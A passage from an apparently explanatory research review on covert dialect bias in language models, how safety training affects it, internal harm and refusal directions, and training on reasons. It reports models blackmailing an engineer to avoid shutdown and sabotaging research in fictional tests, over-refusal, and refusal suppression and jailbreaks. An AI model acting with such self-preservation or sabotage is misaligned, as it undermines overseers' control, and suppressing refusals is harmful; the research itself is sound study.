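The dialect also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. When the defendant was described as guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. Real trials don't work this way, but the results suggest that the associations can influence decisions about people.

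### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues tested how safety training affects these stereotypes by comparing GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. They scored the adjectives each model linked most strongly with African Americans or with the dialect from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Type of stereotype | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt (prompt names the group) | −0.22 | 1.05 |
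| Covert (prompt contains only the dialect) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes went from slightly negative to clearly positive. The small change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. The comparison covers only two models, which differ in more than human feedback, so it can't show that human feedback caused the whole change in overt stereotypes.

### Later models

The models in that 2024 study are now old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) gave the same tweet pairs to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, all trained to be helpful and harmless, and had them rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models still gave the African American English versions lower scores on positive traits and higher scores on negative ones.

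The differences were mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet separately. They were usually larger when the models saw both versions together, and in DeepSeek-V3 the average effect grew by about half. This is worrying for uses such as ranking job applicants, where a model compares people directly. However, some of the largest gaps were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which could describe the tweet as much as the person who wrote it. The gap for determination, which is more clearly about the person, was close to zero when the models rated tweets separately.

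Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often increased the bias in side-by-side comparisons. This may not contradict the 2024 finding that overt stereotypes are more positive, because Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect, while Hofmann and colleagues named the racial group. Safety training could have improved answers about the group without affecting answers about the dialect.

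Evidence on newer models comes from other kinds of tests. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) ran about 45,000 prompts on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In one task, the models filled a blank in a sentence with one of several groups. They refused 13.6% of race prompts when the description was negative and 3.4% when it was positive. For caste, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. When the models did answer, they almost always chose the stereotypical group. A model can therefore convey a caste ranking by saying which caste is "pure", even if it refuses to say which is "polluted".

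The team, from the AI security company Enkrypt AI, concludes that models counter stereotypes in explicit tasks and reproduce them in implicit ones, but their figures only partly support this. When the models were asked to choose which of two people should get authority or resources, they refused 16% of the time and picked the stereotypical option in 98% of the remaining cases. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher on these direct questions (100%) than on sentence completion (57%). Overt bias therefore seems to persist in some current models when a question forces a choice between groups.

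### Association tests

The implicit association test measures people's implicit attitudes by timing how quickly they sort words and faces, or words and names. It records, for example, whether they are faster when "Black" shares a key with unpleasant words. Language models have no comparable reaction time, so *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the model pairs each word on a list with one of two groups. Models that looked unbiased when asked directly still tended to make stereotypical pairs. On average, they also made decisions that disadvantaged marginalised groups.

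Researchers have found similar splits between overt and covert bias for other groups. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". However, *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect is strong in some models and weak or absent in others. It also warns that earlier tests did not separate a model's associations from its willingness to do the task.

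### Word associations before and after alignment

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used a word association test to compare the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which has the same pretraining but also went through post-training, including safety training. The 9,232 prompts differed in how openly they asked about a stereotype but were closely matched in length, word order and content. An implicit prompt asks the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An explicit prompt asks how far the model agrees that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Other prompts used words for guilt and general negativity.

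| Measure | Unbiased result | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment sharply reduced explicit bias but increased implicit bias. Some of that increase may come from better instruction following. Base models often do such tasks erratically, which pushes their results towards 50%, so alignment could have made models express an existing association more consistently without strengthening it.

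Sun and colleagues propose that the increase occurs because "black" and "white" can refer to races or colours. When the context is ambiguous, they suggest, the aligned model tends to read the words as colours, so the safety training that applies to race has no effect. When they replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's implicit bias fell to 38.5%, below the unbiased 50%. When they made clear that the words were colours, the bias was 93.6%, almost the same as with no clarification.

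They looked for the same pattern inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the model's internal activations for "black" and "white" in a test prompt and inserted them into a new prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They then calculated

race-blind score = change in probability of "colour" − change in probability of "race"

A positive score means that the activations push the model towards colour, and a negative one means that they push it towards race.

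| Source of the activations | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit prompt with "black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| Implicit prompt that makes clear they are colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Implicit prompt with names instead | −0.038 | −0.345 |
| Explicit prompt with "black" and "white" | −0.051 | 0.005 |

The aligned model processed the ambiguous words much as it processed colours. It still had the concept of race, since the names produced a strong shift towards it. The base model leaned slightly towards race in every case.

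### Making the racial meaning clearer

If the model is biased because it misses the racial meaning of "black" and "white", restoring that meaning should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues recorded the 8B model's activations for these words in a short text that was clearly about race. They then reran the implicit prompts with these activations in place of the original ones, a form of steering. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The effect was strongest in the early layers and mostly disappeared after layer 18 of 32.

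Fine-tuning the model on 431 questions that used the words ambiguously, with answers that treated them as races, worked better. It reduced implicit bias to 42.4%, and training only the early layers had the same effect. Explicit bias fell from 61.1% to 11.5% with the early layers and 0.5% with all layers. But the model trained in all layers failed to give a usable answer on about 17% of the questions in a separate bias test, compared with less than 1% before fine-tuning.

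The steering result supports the proposed explanation, although most of the bias remained. The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because the training answers described racial disparities and corporate bias, so the model may have learned to discuss discrimination as well as to recognise race. The starting figure of 61.1% also shows that the 8B model was highly biased even when asked openly, so recognising race can't have been enough to trigger effective safeguards. The largest behavioural contrast comes from the 70B model, but the internal evidence comes from the 8B model, and it isn't clear that the same explanation fits both.

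### Running the preference training

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of preference training more directly, by measuring both kinds of bias before and after training Llama 3 8B. They applied three training methods, including DPO, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They also tried DPO on Mistral 7B and trained Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF and a third preference dataset. They measured covert bias with matched-guise probing and overt bias with prompts that named racial groups.

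Covert bias barely changed with any of the methods, models or datasets. In Llama 3, DPO raised the average association between personality traits and African American English by 0.175, but the standard deviation was only 0.031, so good and bad traits moved by similar amounts. The model still linked each dialect with mostly the same traits as before. Overt bias changed more, but the measurements were noisy because there are only a few words for each racial group. None of the models' overt stereotypes became as positive as GPT-3.5's.

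Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made both overt and covert bias harder to change. DPO's average effect on covert trait associations fell from 0.175 to 0.053. This could matter in practice because developers usually do supervised fine-tuning first.

Barnhart and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 of the Anthropic examples into African American English, in case the models had been trained on too little of the dialect. Training on these translations made little difference to the overall pattern. But the translated examples still covered the same topics, such as theft, and nothing in them would train a model to judge speakers of the dialect more fairly. The team trained only small sets of added parameters in fairly small models, so full training might have a larger effect.

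Kondapally and colleagues targeted dialect bias more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the African American English version of a tweet the same score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the average gap between the two versions' scores narrowed for about half of the traits and widened for the others. The results were no more consistent in side-by-side comparisons. Training on examples that address covert bias can therefore change it, but this method did not reliably remove it.

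### Reward models and dialect

The reward models used in training may also be less accurate on dialect. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used rules to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into African American English. They then tested whether 17 reward models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

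Some of the mistakes affect safety. When a question in standard English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model gave a refusal the higher score. When the same question left out "is" and the possessive "'s", the model gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the datasets used to train these models, which could explain part of the drop.

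All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in standard English than to the machine-translated versions. The quality of the translations may partly explain this, since reviewers in an earlier study gave one of the translation methods only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models preferred standard English, nine preferred African American English and two showed no clear preference. This test is also imperfect, because the human-written texts had no prompts and came mostly from social media.

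The reward models also gave higher scores to replies in standard English when the user wrote in African American English. Training on these scores would discourage a chatbot from using African American English, but would not necessarily bias it against people who use the dialect. Some users may prefer standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

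### Stating an identity or using a dialect

Models may also treat users differently depending on whether users state their identity or only signal it through dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and collected more than 24,000 responses. In some prompts, the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no profile but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

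Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the prompt included a Black identity than when it included a White one. The prompts differed only in the identity label, which is good evidence that the label mattered. Qwen never refused. Haq and Saldías also report that dialect reduced refusals to near zero, an effect they call a "dialect jailbreak".

Their counts support a less dramatic conclusion. About 98% of the 1,743 refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 were clear refusals on policy grounds. There were 630 evasions when the user said he was Black, 116 when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 when it was in standard English with no profile. Leaving out the profile therefore seems to explain most of the drop. Only Singaporean English, with 16, had clearly fewer evasions than standard English.

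Answers to dialect prompts were also slightly more negative about the people they described, which Haq and Saldías interpret as weaker filtering. The differences between groups were at most about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment shows that a stated racial label can change a model's behaviour more than a dialect does. It doesn't show that writing in a dialect gets a model to help with something dangerous, because the sentences were not harmful requests.

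### Three explanations for the gap

Hofmann and colleagues argue that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism. They also point out that developers filter out and penalise open racism but do nothing about covert racism. On this second explanation, the improvement in overt bias could be real but not carry over to covert bias. A third possibility is that the implicit tests measure ordinary associations between words. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

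| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training hides the bias | The old overt stereotypes remain inside the model and return if the safety training is disabled. Making race more obvious reduces biased answers. |
| Training never reaches the covert bias | Covert bias is about the same before and after ordinary safety training, but training on relevant examples reduces it. |
| The tests measure word association | Scores stay high when the words have no racial meaning, and they are a poor guide to how a model treats people. |

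The first explanation has some support from Sun and colleagues, who found that making race more obvious reduced bias. When they asked an aligned model to describe its own internal states, some of the descriptions were openly racist, but the model could have invented them. A better test would be to disable the safety training and see whether the overt stereotypes came back, but none of these studies did this. Saying that a model hides its bias also suggests that it intends to deceive, and these results can be explained without such an intention.

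For dialect, the second explanation fits better. Covert bias changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, or when Barnhart and colleagues ran the training themselves. Neither result is surprising if the preference data contain almost no examples of dialect prejudice. The partial success of Kondapally and colleagues also fits, although a more consistent improvement would have been stronger evidence. The rise in Llama 3 70B's implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4% fits less well, because training clearly changed those answers, even if unintentionally.

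Word association may explain much of that result. The aligned model's score was nearly the same when "black" was clearly a colour, and it fell below 50% when names made race clear. The model may therefore have been linking a dark colour with unpleasant words, an association common in English. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for judging the output, but a pairing that meets it does not show that the model applies the association to people.

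Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, tested seven models on Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that developed in cities among young people from many backgrounds, with words from Surinamese, Moroccan and other languages. The models paired 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents with names that suggested a migration background or none. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80. These high scores are further reason for caution, because a model could get them just by knowing who tends to use the words.

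The models' implicit scores also correlated with their explicit ratings of who speaks Straattaal, at 0.58, or 0.67 when the prompts named the groups. Among 83 people who took similar tests, the correlation was only 0.19. The comparison is loose, because the models' correlations are across models and instructions, while the human correlation is across people. Still, the models' two scores may reflect much the same knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) similarly describes the results of its association test as explicit links between words, not unconscious attitudes.

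However, word association can't easily explain the matched-guise results. The two texts in that test have the same meaning, but the dialect changes the model's decisions about convictions and sentences as well as its choice of adjectives. Bai and colleagues also found biased decisions, which suggests that some associations affect how models treat people. *From Minds to Models* (2026) recommends checking association tests against decision tests on the same models, which would show when a high association score predicts unfair treatment.

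## How models represent different harms internally

Different kinds of harm share a signal in a language model's activations, but each also has a part of its own. Researchers can measure both, and Sun and colleagues used such measurements to show that Llama 3 tended to treat "black" and "white" as colours. Applied to harm in general, the same methods suggest why safety training carries over between categories, and why it often does so only partly. The measurements require access to a model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models that are small by current standards, usually with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

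### Finding a direction

At each layer, a model represents each piece of a prompt as a list of several thousand numbers. To find a direction for harm, researchers record this list for many harmful prompts and many harmless ones, average each set and subtract:

direction = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Suppose the list had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 5) on harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction of (2, 0), so only the first number would track harm. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 prompts of each kind, though some researchers use as few as 32.

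To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the model processes a harmless prompt:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

Here α sets the strength of the intervention. If the model now refuses to explain how to bake a cake, the direction helps cause refusal and isn't just correlated with it.

The subtraction picks up every difference between the two sets of prompts, including vocabulary and style. Maruyama, Pace and colleagues, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, tracked directions for seven harms across 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3. Even at the start of training, the directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. When they reworded the test prompts, early scores for some harms fell from about 0.9 to between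 0.6 and 0.8. The untrained model scored near chance only when each harmless prompt was a cleaned-up copy of a harmful one.

The direction also depends on how researchers record the activations. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compared recording methods at the same layer and found directions that were nearly at right angles to each other. Each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts under the other method, with an AUROC of 0.91–0.99, so directions that look unrelated can carry much the same information.

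### One refusal direction or several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. Strengthening it made models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them answer harmful ones. In 2025, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found several independent directions that control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether different kinds of refusal have different directions.

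Researchers extracted 11 directions from each of three models. Six came from safety or policy refusals, such as those for hate speech, help with crime and professional advice. Four came from requests that a model can't fulfil or understand, such as incomplete questions, and one came from harmless questions in *XSTest*. In Gemma 2, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly unrelated. But the safety directions resembled one another more than they resembled the rest, so refusals of different harms have more in common than refusals overall.

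Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma raised its refusal rate by almost the same amount. Gemma had originally refused the test prompts half the time. With a direction added, it refused 92–100% of those it should refuse and 93–100% of the harmless ones. Rates this close to the maximum leave little room for the directions to differ. In the other two models, the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect than the others, raising refusals only to 65–70% in Llama 3 and hardly changing them in Qwen.

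The directions differed more in the style of refusal they produced. The direction for incomplete requests made the model say briefly that it was confused, and one for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human. Some safety directions produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers, and others produced warnings about danger or illegality. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar split between refusals based on missing knowledge and those based on safety. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more, but changed the reason they gave.

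Joad and colleagues traced this pattern with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They found a small core of features that appear in many kinds of refusal and a long tail of others that appear in only one or a few, such as a feature linked to legal disclaimers. Safety training on one harm could strengthen the shared core and so increase refusals for other harms, but their experiment involved no training.

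### Recognising a harm and refusing it

A refusal direction need not represent harm, because a model could recognise a harm without refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at different points in the input: the end of the user's request, and the end of the whole input, after the fixed markers that chat software adds.

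For harmful prompts that the model went on to answer, activations at the end of the request were closer to those for other harmful prompts. By the end of the whole input, they were closer to those for harmless prompts that it answered. Harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The model seems to represent harm first and then, a few tokens later, determine whether it will refuse.

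In Llama 2, the directions at these two points had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Low similarity is weak evidence on its own, since different recording methods can produce it. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore put each request inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

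A reader of their online summary objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by leading the model to produce words associated with refusal. That would limit what we can learn about refusal from this direction, but the harmfulness direction still changed the model's judgement of the request.

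Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal depends on in OLMo-3 by swapping parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. Refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgements depended on much more of what the model represents about right and wrong. Comparisons with other models were mixed, and in Llama 3.1 refusal seemed to depend on broader moral content.

The separation gives a more precise way to describe a model's mistakes:

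| | Weak refusal signal | Strong refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak harm signal** | The model answers. If the request is harmful, it did not recognise the harm. | The model refuses. If the request is harmless, this is over-refusal. |
| **Strong harm signal** | The model recognises the harm but does not act on it. | The model recognises the harm and refuses. |

Karne's softly worded requests mostly belong in the top left, because the softer wording lowered Gemma's harm signal. In another example, *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading Gemma 3 4B's activations detected self-harm posts with an AUROC of 0.97 on one dataset but 0.82 on another. On the second dataset, the posts that such classifiers missed often used metaphors, described legal cases or news, or referred to pop culture. More refusal training is unlikely to help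 with those posts.

The harmful prompts that Zhao and colleagues' models answered belong in the bottom left. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, also belong there because they weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal fairly strong. In these cases, a developer would want to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing. *HARC* (2026) is a fine-tuning method meant to do this by coupling the harm and refusal directions.

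Other cases are harder to classify. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that accept both text and images reliably refuse openly harmful text but often fail to refuse a risky combination of image and text. The researchers added the difference in activations between these two situations to the failed cases, which increased refusals. The models could therefore refuse such inputs, but the added difference may have contained a harm signal, a refusal signal or both.

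The harm signal is also too noisy to sort individual requests with confidence. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector called Latent Guard, which caught 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion on one model, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3. But *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that Latent Guard had an AUROC of only 0.65 on its pooled test data, and that reading one layer with a learned direction raised this to 0.81. It also found that Llama Guard 3 ranked requests in much the same order after rewording, although many of them fell below its alarm threshold. Some of Latent Guard's apparent advantage may therefore come from where Llama Guard's threshold is set.

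### What different harms have in common

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier for each of 55 narrow harms, such as employment scams and racial hate, on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, with each classifier defining a direction. In almost every layer, a single dominant direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation captured by all 55. This overlap may help explain why training on one harm can help with another.

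That figure probably overstates how much the harms share. The researchers trained each classifier on only ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary instructions from Alpaca. If all the harmful prompts differ from Alpaca in style, all 55 directions will partly capture that difference. The words that scored highest included "say", "the" and "Halifax". Average accuracy fell from 90% on similar prompts to 65% on prompts from other datasets. After the researchers removed each classifier's direction from the activations, new classifiers were still accurate, so a single direction did not contain all the information about harm.

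Maruyama and colleagues found more separation with larger samples. In OLMo 3, violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the general harm direction throughout training, while privacy was furthest from it, followed by hate speech. Some of this arrangement was visible before training, so shared vocabulary probably explains part of it.

### Isolating what is specific to a category

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated the part of each harm's representation that is shared across harms from the rest. They matched harmful and harmless prompts more closely than most earlier studies did. In one pair, the first prompt asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the second asks for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. Because the wording is nearly identical, the difference between the model's activations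 on the two prompts should reflect style less.

For each of 11 categories, the team averaged the difference over 100 pairs to get a category direction, v_c. Another 100 pairs from all the categories gave a general harm direction, which they scaled to length 1 and which appears here as v_g. The category residual is what remains of v_c after subtracting the part that lies along v_g:

residual = v_c − (v_c · v_g) v_g

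The dot product v_c · v_g multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. It measures how far v_c extends along the general harm direction.

With only two numbers in each list, suppose v_g = (0.6, 0.8) and v_c = (4, 2). Then:

- v_c · v_g = 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4
- shared part = 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2)
- residual = (4, 2) − (2.4, 3.2) = (1.6, −1.2)

The dot product of the residual and v_g is 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the two are at right angles, or orthogonal. The shared part has length 4 and the residual has length 2.

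To test whether residuals contain information about harm or only about the topic, Park and colleagues added them to the activations for harmless instructions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then asked each model whether the instruction could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues had.

| Effect on judgements of harm | Categories |
|---|---|
| Largest | Hate, harassment and violence; adult content |
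| Smaller increase | Child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation |
| Weak or near zero | Malware; economic harm; fraud; political campaigning; financial advice |

The categories ranked in nearly the same order in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. The effect for fraud may be weak because the general direction already captures most of what makes fraud harmful, so that the residual mainly contains its topic. A weak effect therefore doesn't mean that the models don't represent fraud as harmful.

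Residuals also made models refuse harmless instructions, but the ranking of categories was less consistent across models, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. The adult content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked only fifth in Llama. In Qwen, the hate residual raised judgements of harm by 61 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1% of cases, while the illegal activity residual raised judgements of harm by 5 points and caused refusals in 7%. This supports the view that recognition and refusal are separate and suggests that the connection between them varies by category.

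These effects are hard to compare in size between models because Qwen needed a much stronger push. Park and colleagues also measured refusal by searching for stock phrases, which can miss some refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from Qwen2.5 7B at a standard temperature setting and found that a list of common refusal openings matched only 76% of the refusals that a panel of other models identified. Park and colleagues searched the whole answer, which should catch more, but their list could still miss a soft refusal.

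They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. The residuals therefore cover only harms that the model already handles correctly, and harms that it fails to recognise might be represented differently.

### How a residual can strengthen general harm

A residual contains none of the general harm direction at the layer where researchers extract it. But when Park and colleagues added a residual at one layer, the activations in later layers usually moved closer to the general harm direction. The shift was larger than for random directions that were also orthogonal to general harm, and it grew with the size of the added vector.

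This happens because each layer computes new activations from the old ones. Suppose a later layer measures the activation's component along the residual and adds half that amount along the general harm direction. Adding a residual of length 2 would leave the general harm component unchanged at first, but the later layer would then raise it by 1. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a related finding about refusal, that orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent when researchers intervene on them.

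A model may therefore compute its shared representation of harmfulness partly from its representations of specific categories. For example, it might first represent a request as sexual content involving a child, then use that information to represent the request as harmful. If so, a category could have a distinct representation in early layers and still benefit from training that teaches the model to refuse whatever it represents as harmful in later layers.

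### Reading ten categories from one activation

Models' activations also contain enough information to tell harms apart. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify ten categories of harm from Qwen2.5 7B's activations at the end of a prompt. All 10,583 training prompts and 982 test prompts were harmful, so the classifier could not succeed merely by detecting harm.

The AUROC ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate and averaged 0.937. Suicide and self-harm scored 0.949, though only 38 test prompts belonged to that category. With shuffled labels, the average was 0.497, about chance level.

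However, the average was already 0.903 in the first of the model's 28 blocks, before most of the processing that could extract a prompt's meaning, so much of the information may come from the prompt's wording. The classifier also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when deciding whether to refuse. Adding a direction tests that more directly.

### A shared mechanism for harmful answers

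Writing a harmful answer is a different process from recognizing or refusing a harmful request, but it too appears to have a large shared component. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* estimated how much each parameter contributed to harmful answers and to ordinary tasks, then set to zero the parameters that mattered for harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks.

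This removed about 0.0005–0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers fell sharply, even in tests that stopped the model from refusing. Removing a matched random set of parameters did not have this effect. The models kept most of their other abilities, but became worse at following instructions and refused more harmless requests, including some about financial advice.

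Parameters that the researchers identified using one kind of harm also contributed to others. For example, removing those that supported malware substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The researchers had filtered out prompts that fit both categories, so overlap between the prompts is a less likely explanation. In Qwen2.5 14B, the parameters for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably, while those for malware and trivia questions hardly overlapped.

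The altered models could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain their risks. The ability to write harmful answers is therefore at least partly separate from the ability to recognise harmful requests. The shared parameters are necessary for most harmful answers but not sufficient, since writing malware, for example, also takes ordinary programming skill.

### What this says about uneven transfer

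A shared core would explain why training on illegal acts alone made Del Pinal and colleagues' models safer on misinformation, and the category-specific parts would explain why training without misinformation examples worked less well than broad training. In the two-number example above, training on other categories might teach a model to respond only to the shared part of the harm, which has a length of 4, while direct training could use the whole direction, with a length of about 4.5. The transfer ratio would then be roughly 0.9, and it would fall as the residual grew. In real models, refusals don't scale so neatly with the length of a direction, and researchers have not yet checked whether internal similarity between harms predicts transfer.

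Studies have shown that safety training changes a model's internals. Reblitz-Richardson found that post-training built most of OLMo-3's refusal direction, and that similarity to the finished direction did not grow during the last stage of pretraining. The study of harmful answers, which used the same family of models, found that the mechanism behind those answers became easier to separate from ordinary abilities during alignment, particularly once preference training began. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, showed no such separation in tests that disabled refusal.

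There is also some evidence that training brings models' representations of different harms closer together. Maruyama and colleagues found that OLMo 3's privacy and hate speech directions moved somewhat towards its general harm direction during supervised fine-tuning. They did not test whether the model handled privacy requests more safely as a result. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured both activations and behaviour in models that answer questions about images and locate things in them. Safety fine-tuning moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for openly harmful text. Refusals of harmful requests to locate something rose by 76–90 percentage points, while over-refusal rose by 2.3–3.5 points. The comparison doesn't establish that the shift in activations caused the rise in refusals.

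Models that refuse equally well can also differ internally, so refusal scores don't measure some lasting effects of earlier training. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to two versions of each of three small Qwen1.5 models. One version of each model had previously been trained on 1,000 harmful examples. After safety training, both versions gave almost no harmful answers, but the one previously trained on harmful examples generally had more words for dangerous goals and methods among the 20 most prominent words in its intermediate activations. The gap was small, at about 0.1 extra words in the 4-billion-parameter model, and varied between the eight kinds of harm. That version also became unsafe faster when the researchers later trained both versions on harmful examples.

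The most direct explanation of uneven transfer is still a conjecture. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do. They suggest that fine-tuning often changes the shared refusal signal but not the more specific harm signals. This could explain why narrow training spreads so easily but can still miss a harm that the model doesn't detect, though they leave testing to future work.

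Comparing Park and colleagues' results with those of Kumar and colleagues suggests that category-specific signals are not mainly an obstacle to transfer, because the categories with the strongest residual effects were the safest after training. In the six categories whose residuals increased judgements of harm, Kumar and colleagues' models gave harmful answers to between 0% and 22% of prompts after standard DPO, compared with 24% to 44% in the other five. A distinctive harm signal may help by giving the model a second way to recognise the harm. But the two studies used different models and slightly different category definitions, and four of the six safer categories were also the most common in the training data. The models handled the two rare ones, adult content and child sexual abuse, better than the small number of training examples would suggest.

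## Training on reasons instead of refusals

A safety example shows a model how to answer one harmful request, but not how to treat others. A model that learns to refuse a request for a fake invoice could be learning not to help people deceive each other, not to help with crime, or just to avoid the word "fake", and each lesson would lead to different behaviour on other requests. Several teams have therefore tried training on reasons, and their models often behaved better in situations far from the training data. However, the largest improvements were in the models' own conduct, such as whether they blackmail someone. No study has shown that training on reasons narrows the gap between stated and implied harm more than training on refusals does.

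### Identical examples, different lessons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Model Spec Midtraining* using preferences about cheese. They wrote two descriptions of how a model should behave. In both, the model preferred certain cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie, but one description attributed these preferences to affordability and the other to a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents discussing the first description and another copy on synthetic documents discussing the second. They then fine-tuned both on the same chats about cheese.

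The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The chats were identical, so the difference must come from the reasons the models had read beforehand. A set of refusals could be ambiguous in the same way as the chats about cheese.

### Anthropic's blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behaviour in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in its training data. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no software tools. The paper suggests that where safety training leaves such a gap, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including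 science fiction about dangerous AI.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Researchers tried several ways to reduce this. They first generated scenarios with a structure similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned it on those. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

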